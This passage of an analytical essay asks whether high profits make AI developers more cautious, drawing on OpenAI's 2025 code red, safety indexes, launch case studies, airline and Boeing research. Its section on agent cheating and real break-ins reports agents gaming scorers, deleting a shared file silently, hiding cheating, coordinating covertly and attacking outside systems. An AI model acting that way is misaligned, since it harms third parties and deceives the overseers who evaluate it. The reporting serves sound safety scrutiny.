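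Leike resigned days after the launch, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI moved the rest of his team to other parts of the company.

### The code red of December 2025

Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, and it topped several industry rankings. In a memo to OpenAI's employees on 1 December, Altman declared a code red to improve ChatGPT. Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*, noted that the two companies had swapped roles since Google's emergency three years earlier. ChatGPT still had more users, with 800 million a week to Gemini's 650 million a month, but Gemini was growing fast.

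OpenAI ranked emergencies as yellow, orange or red, and had already declared a code orange over ChatGPT's quality, according to Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a ‘code red’*. Under the code red, it delayed advertising, AI agents for health and shopping, and a personal assistant called Pulse, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *OpenAI’s ‘code red’ forces slowdown in health AI agents*. Altman also told teams to pause work on the video app Sora 2, Keegan reported in *OpenAI races to release updated ChatGPT in response to Gemini*.

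OpenAI put off advertising, which would have brought in money it was short of, because ChatGPT's subscribers were its main source of income and it needed to keep them. It had signed deals worth $1.4 trillion, and its internal forecasts suggested that it needed about $200 billion in annual revenue by 2030 to turn a profit. Its code red therefore narrowed the company's work, which would leave reviewers fewer launches to check, whereas Google's code red had produced plans for more than 20 new products.

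OpenAI did hurry one release. It had planned to launch its next model, GPT-5.2, later in December but moved the date forward to the 9th because of pressure from competitors, The Verge's sources said in *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 'code red' response to Google is coming next week*. GPT-5.2 came out on 11 December, less than a month after GPT-5.1. Some employees had reportedly asked for more time to improve it, according to *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after ‘code red’ memo*.

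Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, denied that the code red had determined the release date of GPT-5.2. She told reporters that it had helped with the release but that the model had been "in the works for a while" (Fortune, 2025). Executives said that business customers had been trying the model for several weeks, which would mean OpenAI had finished it before Altman's memo. This is compatible with The Verge's account, since OpenAI could have finished the model on its normal schedule and then released it early.

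Nobody has reported that OpenAI shortened GPT-5.2's safety tests or overruled a safety reviewer. Simo said OpenAI released models only when it was confident that staff had followed the safety protocols. The weeks of customer trials are weak evidence that they did, because companies such as Notion and Shopify were testing how well the model worked, and a model can be excellent at spreadsheets and still give dangerous advice. The employees who wanted a delay apparently wanted to make the product better rather than safer.

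Inside Telecom's *OpenAI Races Ahead in a Code Red Push for GPT-5.2* reported that other employees worried about relying more on users' feedback to improve ChatGPT, because earlier versions had become far too agreeable when OpenAI trained them heavily on the public's responses. People tend to approve of replies that agree with them, and a chatbot that learns from their approval may encourage a troubled person's delusions. On the day GPT-5.2 came out, a new lawsuit alleged that earlier conversations with ChatGPT had contributed to a murder-suicide in Connecticut. Longer testing would not have removed the risk of encouraging delusions if OpenAI was training the chatbot to please people.

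On the day OpenAI released GPT-5.2, Altman said Google's Gemini 3 had "had less of an impact on our metrics than we feared", according to The Standard's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.2 after code red push*.

### Profits and losses in 2026

OpenAI's losses have since grown with its revenue. In November 2026, The Next Web reported that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion (*OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). It therefore spent about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue, while Alphabet spent about 68 cents in the same quarter.

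Meta is also very profitable. Anthropic is the hardest of the four to classify because a comparable profit or loss figure for 2026 is missing. The comparison below groups it with OpenAI because it has financed its growth with investors' money, some of it from Google.

| | Finances | AI Safety Index, July 2026 | Lowest cheating rate of any of its models, Gray Swan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $40.6 billion operating income, third quarter of 2026 (Alphabet) | C (2.01) | 8.0% |
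| Meta | Very profitable, about $160 billion revenue in 2024 | D+ (1.32) | No score reported |
| OpenAI | $10.9 billion adjusted operating loss, third quarter of 2026 | C (2.28) | 0.8% |
| Anthropic | Growth financed by investors, no comparable figure | C+ (2.66) | 4.1% |

### The AI Safety Index

The grades in the table come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 from public documents, news reports, test results and a survey, which five companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies against absolute standards in six areas, such as risk assessment, governance and information sharing. A company's overall score is the average of its scores in the six areas on the American scale, where an A is worth 4 points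 and a C is worth 2.

No company scored above a C+. OpenAI and Anthropic scored higher than Google and Meta, but OpenAI led Google by only 0.27 points, less than the difference between a C and a C+. The gap between Google and Meta, the two rich companies, was more than twice OpenAI's lead over Google.

The index favors companies that publish a lot. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that companies control what they disclose and that it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice. It could not check the companies' claims independently. The grade also counts whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. A careful but secretive company, or one that disagrees with the institute's politics, would lose points.

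However, openness alone does not explain the order. Without the information-sharing grade, the other five letter grades average about 2.4 for Anthropic, 2.0 for OpenAI, 1.8 for Google and 1.0 for Meta. In the index's section on current harms, which relies more on outside tests of the models, Anthropic got a B-, OpenAI and Google a C, and Meta a D-.

All four companies have also weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models approached certain dangers, and some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. According to one reviewer, this has "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) pointed out that voluntary safety rules had begun to erode before governments had replaced them with anything durable.

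Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development within days of each other, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause too, but none offered to stop first. Two of the four companies that weakened their promises had large profits and two had grown on investors' money, so a shortage of cash can't explain this retreat.

### How often the agents cheat

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI for security and safety, launched a public record of its results in December 2026. Its reward hacking test measures how often an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) cheats to complete an ordinary job. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios, according to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent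 had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without telling anyone.

The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1 percent. Google's Gemini 4 models cheated in 8.0 to 19.5 percent. Faisal gives no figure for Meta. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, cheated more than most. Some came from the chip maker Nvidia, one of the most profitable companies in the world, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

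These results are evidence against the idea that losing money makes companies careless, but they reflect differences between particular models more than the companies' finances. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8 percent of runs, nearly eight times as often as Gemini 4 Neon. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1 percent, more than three times as often as Opus 5.5. Differences that large within one company must come mostly from how it trained each model. The small differences among the models that cheated least are also uncertain, since the true rate for Opus 5.5 could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2 to 7.8 percent.

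Faisal reports that Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself but also sells private tests to AI developers. It has a written policy on conflicts of interest.

Other tests had mixed results. In July 2026, FAR.AI, a research organization, measured how much an attacker would have to spend to get a model to help reliably with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The safeguards on Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5 each broke for less than $300, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). But Google's newest models were among the most resistant in Gray Swan's test, which hid malicious instructions in the material an agent reads.

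*GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside the exercise more often than two earlier OpenAI models in a simulated hacking test run by Britain's AI Security Institute. The institute had switched off the filters meant to block such attacks, so the test measured what the model attempted, not what OpenAI's customers would experience. GPT-6 Astra is also an earlier version than the model that did best in Gray Swan's test. Even so, a developer can lead on one measure of good behavior while getting worse on another.

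### Real break-ins, including Anthropic's

Anthropic leads the Future of Life Institute's index, but its models have damaged its reputation for safety. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026 it disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. A configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet, although they were told they were in a simulation. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, where other people's programs could have installed it. Anthropic wrote in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these four cases.

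In a separate case, Muncaster (2026), in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI models had attacked real people and organizations during tests by the British government's AI Security Institute. Stokel-Walker, writing in Scientific American, described the agents' behavior as deceptive (*Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*). The institute had already tested five leading models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked, according to Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

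In October, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had also taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them belonging to US government agencies. In one July case, a small Claude model sent a false tip about unsolved murders to the Philadelphia police. The police marked the tip as spam. Fortune reported that they called the two months Anthropic took to detect and report it "unacceptable".

OpenAI's worst case, in July, was larger and involved about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be working in isolation on a cybersecurity benchmark. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to fool the automatic scorer, and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack five days before OpenAI confirmed its part in it. Google's and Meta's models also broke into companies during tests that year, so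 both rich and loss-making developers had such incidents.

The index's reviewers also criticized Anthropic for "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to an American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that reportedly killed around 120 children. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded that he did not know how the military had used the system, but said the use did not violate the company's limits because a human had made the final decision. Anthropic had earlier given up a Pentagon contract rather than allow unrestricted use of its model.

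In April 2026 Anthropic also limited a release, giving its Mythos model only to selected organizations because the model could find and exploit unknown software flaws without human help. In June it released Fable 5, a successor with more safeguards, to the public. The US Commerce Department ordered Fable 5 suspended within days, citing national security. A company without Google's profits can therefore limit a release, although officials evidently thought Anthropic had not been careful enough. Google later took a similar approach, giving Gemini 4 Argon to cybersecurity defenders first.

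### Few companies, different founders and investors' money

The table has only four companies, so a different choice of companies could reverse the result. OpenAI and Anthropic average 2.47 on the AI Safety Index, and Google and Meta average 1.67. But xAI and Mistral also grew on investors' money, and they scored 0.65 and 0.33. Adding them to the first pair lowers its average to 1.48, below that of Google and Meta. The table shows that a company can lose billions and still match a very profitable one on these measures, but it can't show whether profits or losses affect how careful a company is.

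The companies' founders also had different aims. Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit with a legal duty to benefit humanity. Amodei led its safety team before leaving in 2020 to found Anthropic with his sister Daniela and other colleagues. Both companies attracted people who already worried about dangerous AI, and who may have written more safety rules and published more tests than staff elsewhere would have, whether or not their employer made a profit. Meta and Google built their businesses on advertising and turned to these concerns later, though Google bought DeepMind, which had its own researchers studying the dangers of AI.

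A company that loses money may still have financial slack, since investors can supply it. At the time of the code red, OpenAI was counting on raising another $100 billion, according to Goldman. That would cover more than two years of operating losses at the late 2026 rate. By this measure, OpenAI could also afford to wait a few weeks for a test.

Investors usually want something in return, however. While OpenAI was negotiating a $1 billion investment from Microsoft in 2019, Amodei gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands. The top demand was to protect a promise in OpenAI's charter to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to human-level AI before OpenAI did. Altman agreed. As the deal was closing, Amodei found a new provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from merging with anyone. By Amodei's account, Altman denied that the provision existed,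 so Amodei read it aloud and eventually made another colleague confirm it to Altman directly. Altman says he doesn't remember this.

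## Why profits did not slow the launches

Profit does not distinguish the companies that hurried from those that waited. The table below compares nine decisions made between 2020 and 2026. For each one, the fourth column lists which of the five signs of a rushed launch the evidence supports.

| Decision | Profit | Threat or opportunity | Signs of rushing | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google withholds Meena and LaMDA, 2020–22 | 31% operating margin in 2021 | No rival product, some risk to search revenue | None, since Google did not launch | No general release before ChatGPT |
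| Google releases Bard, 2023 | 26% operating margin in 2022 | Threat to search, 57% of revenue | Overruled review, known defects, some evidence of shortened testing | Public errors, no emergency repairs |
| Microsoft releases Bing Chat, 2023 | 42% operating margin in fiscal 2023 | Chance to take searches from Google | Known defects, cuts to safety staff, emergency repairs | Hostile replies, little market share gained |
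| Google releases its image generator and AI Overviews, 2024 | Very profitable | Pressure to match other AI products | Emergency repairs | Withdrawn pictures, false and dangerous answers |
| Meta releases companion chatbots, 2024 | Very profitable | Chance to increase use of its apps | Safety staff overruled, known defects, Responsible AI unit dissolved | Withdrawn from teenagers two years later |
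| OpenAI releases GPT-4o, 2024 | Loss-making | Contest for customers | Testing squeezed into one week | No alarming test result reported |
| Apple postpones Siri, 2025 | Very profitable | Little immediate threat to iPhone sales | None, since Apple waited | Public release in September 2026 |
| Google releases Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 | About 30.5% operating margin that autumn | Contest for the best model | None clearly, but a late model card | Complaint from 60 British parliamentarians |
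| Anthropic limits the release of Mythos, 2026 | Growth financed by investors | Strong rivals, serious risk of misuse | None | Selected organizations got it first |

Very profitable companies sometimes hurried and sometimes waited, and so did companies that relied on investors' money. Their decisions fit what each company stood to lose or gain better than they fit its profits. Google before ChatGPT and Apple in 2025 could wait without losing many customers. Anthropic fits this explanation badly, because it limited Mythos while it had strong rivals. Competition evidently gives companies more to lose by being cautious, but it doesn't rule caution out.

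It is easy to find a motive for a company once one knows what it did, so the third column deserves some suspicion. Google's change of course is better evidence because we can compare the company before and after ChatGPT. In February 2023 Google had much the same cash and the same underlying model as in October 2022. The big difference was that OpenAI had released ChatGPT, so Google's wealth cannot explain why its behavior changed. Pichai has said that Google would probably have launched a chatbot some months later anyway. If so, ChatGPT affected only the timing of the launch, but that still matters because the claim that high profits make companies cautious is about when they launch.

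### Defending income and attacking a rival's

Google hurried to protect its main source of income, while Microsoft wanted to compete for that income and had little of its own at risk.

This difference probably influenced where each company put its chatbot. Google kept Bard apart from its search engine at first, so a bad answer from Bard did less damage to the product people trusted. Microsoft put its chatbot straight into Bing because it wanted to attract users and Bing had little reputation to lose. Microsoft's launch was bolder, and its chatbot failed more spectacularly.

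Google gave up this separation in May 2024, when it launched AI Overviews. A company that first protects its main product from a new technology can later rebuild the product around it.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a company can either launch a chatbot now or spend three more months fixing it. The chance that a serious flaw reaches the public is 40 percent if the company launches now and 15 percent if it waits, a difference of 25 percentage points. The expected cost of launching now rather than waiting is that difference multiplied by what a flaw would cost the company in repairs, lawsuits and lost trust.

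Waiting also costs the company three months of income from the chatbot, and it may permanently lose customers or miss a chance to win new ones. To estimate the cost of that risk, the company multiplies the extra chance of such a loss from waiting by the future profit at stake. The table applies the method to three situations, and all its figures are invented.

| Invented figures | Established company, no rival | Established company, rival has launched | Challenger with a small share |
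|---|---|---|---|
| Extra chance of a serious flaw if it launches now | 25 points | 25 points | 25 points |
| Cost of a flaw to the company | $4 billion | $4 billion | $0.4 billion |
| **Expected cost of launching now** | **$1 billion** | **$1 billion** | **$0.1 billion** |
| Income missed in three months | $0.2 billion | $0.2 billion | $0.1 billion |
| Extra chance of losing customers, or of missing new ones | 0 points | 5 points | 10 points |
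| Future profit from those customers | $60 billion | $60 billion | $10 billion |
| **Expected cost of waiting** | **$0.2 billion** | **$3.2 billion** | **$1.1 billion** |
| Cheaper choice | Wait | Launch | Launch |

With no rival, the established company saves $0.8 billion by waiting three months. The replacement effect could increase that saving, since the chatbot would take some sales from the company's existing product. After a rival launches, the same wait costs $3.2 billion, so the company does better by launching at once, even though the chatbot is as faulty as before.

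A company deciding whether to hurry a launch weighs what it could lose by launching early against what it could lose by waiting. Its current profit and cash don't change either amount. Future profit does, because a company that earns a lot from the customers it might lose has more reason to hurry.

The challenger also launches, but to win new customers. A flaw harms it only a tenth as much as it harms the established company, because the challenger has few users to disappoint. It would launch early even if the established company had never noticed the new technology.

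The result depends heavily on how much waiting raises the established company's chance of losing its customers, which nobody can measure well. The company should launch early only if waiting adds more than about 1.3 percentage points to that chance, but its managers can't tell 1 point from 5 in an emergency. An executive who believes that weeks decide the winner, as Microsoft's Schillace wrote, will choose the higher figure. The lower figure was probably closer to the truth, since Bing gained so little from its head start.

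The calculation also leaves out harm to people whom the company never has to compensate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. If a flaw did another $10 billion of such harm, launching now would cost $3.5 billion in expectation, more than the $3.2 billion cost of waiting. Most of the cost of waiting is also not a loss to society, because the customers the company loses go to its rival.

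Economists have modeled the same problem more carefully. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarizes several models, including one from 2016 by Armstrong and colleagues in which the value of arriving first can weaken the incentive to be safe. In a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh, two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. They can keep racing forever only if the risk is low. It is harder for them to keep to a slower pace when neither knows how far the other has got.

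### Three ways money could still help

A company might not have enough money to survive a delay. If the established company in the example had $1 billion left and spent $0.5 billion a month, it would run out of cash after two months, so it could not wait three months even if its reviewers advised it to. Financial slack removes that obstacle. Google and Microsoft never faced it, and OpenAI has so far avoided it by raising money from investors.

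A company can also pay for more testing in the same time. Suppose spending an extra $0.1 billion on testers and computers reduced the chance of a flaw from 40 to 25 percent without delaying the launch. In the example, this would save the company $0.6 billion, so it would be worthwhile with or without a rival. Microsoft's automated tests of GPT-4 and OpenAI's hiring of evaluators for GPT-4o were similar.

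Even with enough money, engineers need time to repair what testers find, and the repaired model needs testing again. Money also doesn't help if nobody acts on the results. Microsoft could easily have paid someone to read its support forum in India, and Google's reviewers had already finished their evaluation of Bard when their manager removed the recommendation from it.

Finally, managers who are content with what the company earns might launch a safer product even if, as in the example, they would give up $2.2 billion in expected value. A company with large profits could afford this, which is close to the freedom Peter Thiel had in mind.

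High profits satisfied few of the people in these cases. Sergey Brin and, reportedly, Mark Zuckerberg pressed their staff to be less cautious although both men were already very rich, and at least one of Alphabet's investors wanted higher margins. Apple's managers did hold to a standard of quality, but the company lost few iPhone sales by waiting.

### Airline profits and accidents

The best evidence that profits improve safety comes from airlines. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. She compared each airline's operating margin with its accidents the following year, so the cost of those accidents could not have lowered the margin.

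Accidents are rare, so Rose used a statistical model designed for counting rare events. It gives each airline an accident rate per departure and multiplies this by the number of departures:

expected accidents = departures × exp(b × last year's operating margin + other factors)

The other factors included the length of flights, the airline's experience, the share of foreign flights, the harsh conditions in Alaska and the general improvement in safety over time. Rose estimated b at −0.969, so an operating margin 7.6 percentage points higher, a typical difference in her data, was associated with about 7.4 percent fewer accidents. At the average rate of the early 1980s, accidents would fall from 3.42 to 3.17 per million departures.

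On its own, this estimate is imprecise enough that the true effect could be zero. But the estimate became larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline only with itself in other years. This makes it more likely that a fall in profits itself leads to more accidents, and not just that some airlines have managers who are better at both making money and preventing accidents.

The estimated effect differed by airline size. For the 15 smallest airlines, Rose's most precise estimate implies about a fifth fewer accidents for the same rise in margin. For the six largest, which included American, Delta and United, she found no clear effect. Her accident data were too sparse to establish that the two groups differed, but her data on incidents, meaning hazards that did not end in an accident, did establish a difference. Among the largest airlines, higher profits went with more reported incidents,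 though some of that could be due to better reporting.

Rose suggested that large airlines may find it easier to raise money, or that regulators may watch them more closely. Google and Microsoft could also raise money more easily, but they had no comparable regulator for chatbots.

The airlines were also much less profitable than Alphabet. Between 1981 and 1986, the small ones lost an average of 0.8 cents on each dollar of revenue and the large ones earned 2.3 cents. Alphabet earned 26 cents in 2022. Rose's study supports the claim that a company in financial trouble will become less safe, but it provides little evidence about whether a company that is already very rich would become safer with more money.

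A later study suggests that managers respond to how profits compare with a target. Peter Madsen, a professor at Brigham Young University, examined 133 American airlines and their 915 recorded accidents from 1990 to 2007. According to BYU, accidents were most likely when an airline's profits were close to its target, which Madsen based on its recent performance. For every 10 percent that profits differed from the target in either direction, an accident became 7 percent less likely. Madsen thought that people take risks to reach a goal when they are close to it, often without realizing it.

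If the same were true of software companies, Microsoft would have been in the riskier position in early 2023, because its margin was the same as the year before, while Alphabet's had fallen by five points. Madsen believed his result would hold in other industries but did not test this, and launching a chatbot is very different from maintaining an aircraft. Still, his study offers one reason why high profits might not make managers relaxed, which is that if their company's margin was 42 percent last year, they may see 42 percent as the minimum for this year.

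Researchers also disagree about what companies do when they fall short of their goals. In *Less Likely to Fail*, a study of shipbuilders, Audia and Greve (2006) set out two predictions: managers take more risks if they think they can close the gap, but fewer if they fear for the company's survival. They argued that a firm's resources affect which prediction holds. By that reasoning, Google's cash could have encouraged risk. Its managers had reason to worry about falling behind OpenAI, but a failed chatbot could hardly have bankrupted the company.

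### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Boeing was also profitable when it rushed to keep up with a competitor, and the consequences were far worse. The fullest account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation.

In December 2010 Airbus introduced the A320neo, which promised up to 15 percent better fuel efficiency. The head of Boeing's airliner division, James Albaugh, told employees in January that he didn't think Boeing would respond by putting new engines on its 737. He preferred to design a new airplane for the end of the decade. That spring, the chief executive of American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for more than ten years, warned Boeing that he was about to order hundreds of Airbus planes. By August, Boeing had announced the 737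 MAX, a 737 with new engines.

The larger engines made the plane less stable in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down automatically. The software could act on a reading from one sensor, although the plane had two. In 2015 a Boeing employee asked whether a single faulty sensor could trigger it. Boeing kept the design and left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Faulty readings triggered the software on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

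The committee found pressure on costs and deadlines throughout Boeing's program. Managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room. In 2012 Boeing cut 2,000 hours from its tests of the plane's electronics to save money. It also rejected an additional speed indicator, partly because of the cost. In 2018 a plant supervisor, Ed Pierson, told the 737's general manager that the military would stop production over such safety problems. By Pierson's account, the manager replied that the military "is not a profit-making organization".

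Boeing could have paid for the new airplane, and certainly for 2,000 hours of testing. It had an operating margin of 8.5 percent in 2011, when it chose the new engines. Boeing (2019) reported that its airliner division alone earned $7.9 billion in 2018, a margin of 13 percent. An industry analyst estimated in 2011 that a new airplane would cost about $10 billion and new engines about $3 billion. Between 2013 and 2019, Boeing spent $60.5 billion on dividends and buying back its own shares, more than eight times that $7 billion difference.

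Boeing's hurry was different from Google's. Almost six years passed between the announcement of the 737 MAX and its first commercial flight, and much of the pressure was to save money as well as time. Boeing also had a regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, which approved the plane, and both maintained that the approval had followed the rules. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed the regulator almost as severely as the company, so it would be wrong to attribute the crashes to competition alone. But Boeing hurried even though it knew that a fault in an airplane could kill everyone on board, which weakens the idea that companies rush chatbots only because a chatbot's mistakes seem harmless.

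### Races without rich companies

Competition can make people careless even where no company's profits are involved. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied biologists who compete to be the first to work out and publish the structures of proteins. A public database scores the quality of each structure by objective measures, such as how fine a detail the data can distinguish.

Hill and Stein used facts such as how many papers already discussed a protein to predict how important its structure would seem before scientists began work on it. They then compared structures at the 90th percentile of predicted importance with those at the 10th. Scientists were 60 percent more likely to be racing a competitor for the more promising structures. They finished those structures more than two months sooner, and the quality was 0.7 standard deviations lower, which is a large difference.

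To check whether important proteins are just harder to study, Hill and Stein looked at publicly funded groups whose mission was to cover many kinds of protein and who cared less about publishing first. The link between a protein's importance and poor-quality work was weaker in these groups. In a separate survey experiment, scientists led to expect strong competition planned to work faster and make fewer quality checks. The publicly funded groups were more careful because they had less to gain from coming first, and nothing in the study suggests they were richer.

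Other scientists eventually redid many of the poor structures, which restored most of the lost quality. This partly supports Schillace's view that a company can fix things later. But redoing a typical structure cost around $120,000, and a poor protein structure does less damage before it is fixed than a chatbot that gives dangerous advice.

Hill and Stein (2023), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that scientific teams beaten to a discovery were only 2.6 percent less likely to publish, though winners did receive more attention. In a survey of 877 structural biologists, respondents overestimated both the chance of being beaten and how much they would lose, according to iSchools, an association of information schools. Executives who think a few weeks will decide the future of search may be making the same mistake.

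An experiment on an imaginary AI race supports a similar conclusion, but its evidence is weaker. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe choice paid more and moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of one. It also raised the risk of a setback if that player won or tied, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the version of the game.

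The researchers had expected players to be more careful at 90 percent than at 60, but found no significant difference. Players' general attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices either. When the researchers looked for other patterns among the 338 participants, the most reliable was that people chose the unsafe option more often after their opponent had just done so. Falling behind also seemed to encourage unsafe choices, but this result was significant in only one of the two main versions of the analysis, so the paper's title overstates the evidence.

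Fernández Domingos and Han did not vary how much money players started with, which would have directly tested the claim that financial slack encourages caution. Their result does resemble the order of events in 2022 and 2023, when Google lowered its standards soon after OpenAI released a chatbot that Google would have considered unready.

### Objections

Google's future profits were in danger, so one could argue that it needed its cash to keep shareholders loyal and therefore had no slack in Cyert and March's sense. Thiel could add that he was describing a company with no serious competitors, which Google no longer was.

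This is a reasonable defense of Thiel, but it changes the claim to one about secure companies, and a company can be very rich without being secure. To apply this version, an outsider needs to know whether a rival is about to appear, which can't be learned from a company's accounts. The defense also fits Microsoft poorly, because the search revenue Microsoft hoped to win was small for a company of its size.

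If slack means having nothing to lose by waiting, then any company that hurries would be counted as having had none. The claim that slack makes companies cautious could then never be wrong, and it would no longer help anyone predict what a company will do.

**The launches were careful enough.** Both companies took real precautions, and Google's managers may have been right to release Bard over their reviewers' objections.

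This argument works well for Bard but less well for Bing Chat, because Microsoft could have set its limit on conversations before the launch. But whether or not Google judged the danger correctly, its decision to overrule a reviewer counts against the strong form of the slack claim, which is that a rich company will wait when its reviewers ask. Google had the money to wait and decided that waiting was not worth it.

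**The harm was small.** None of the accounts of Bard or the new Bing in early 2023 describes either one causing a death or serious injury. The companies may have foreseen this, and people often take less care with small risks than with large ones. If so, their behavior in 2023 is a poor guide to what they would do with a model that could cause serious harm.

Some evidence supports this view. Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to cybersecurity defenders before the public, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model a high risk of disaster stops the race. But Boeing hurried a product that could obviously kill, and participants in the AI race game often chose the unsafe option even when the maximum risk was 90 percent. Google's managers released Bard after employees had warned that its advice about flying and diving could be fatal. The managers may have expected few people to follow such advice, but they did not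 know that nobody would.

Insiders who talk to reporters are not a fair sample of employees. The two main press investigations relied on a few dozen people at most, while each company had around 200,000 employees. Someone who thought a launch review had gone well had little reason to call a journalist, and a former employee may hold a grudge.

The main facts do not depend on how typical these people were. A recording, Jen Gennai's own statements and Microsoft's admission about its test in India support the most important ones.

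The objection is much stronger against any estimate of how often rich companies overrule their reviewers. Google may have postponed dozens of products on its reviewers' advice without any newspaper reporting it. The table has the same weakness, because each of its nine decisions became public through a launch, a leak or an announcement. Rose could calculate accident rates because American airlines had to report every accident and their number of flights. AI companies don't have to report how many launches they review or delay.
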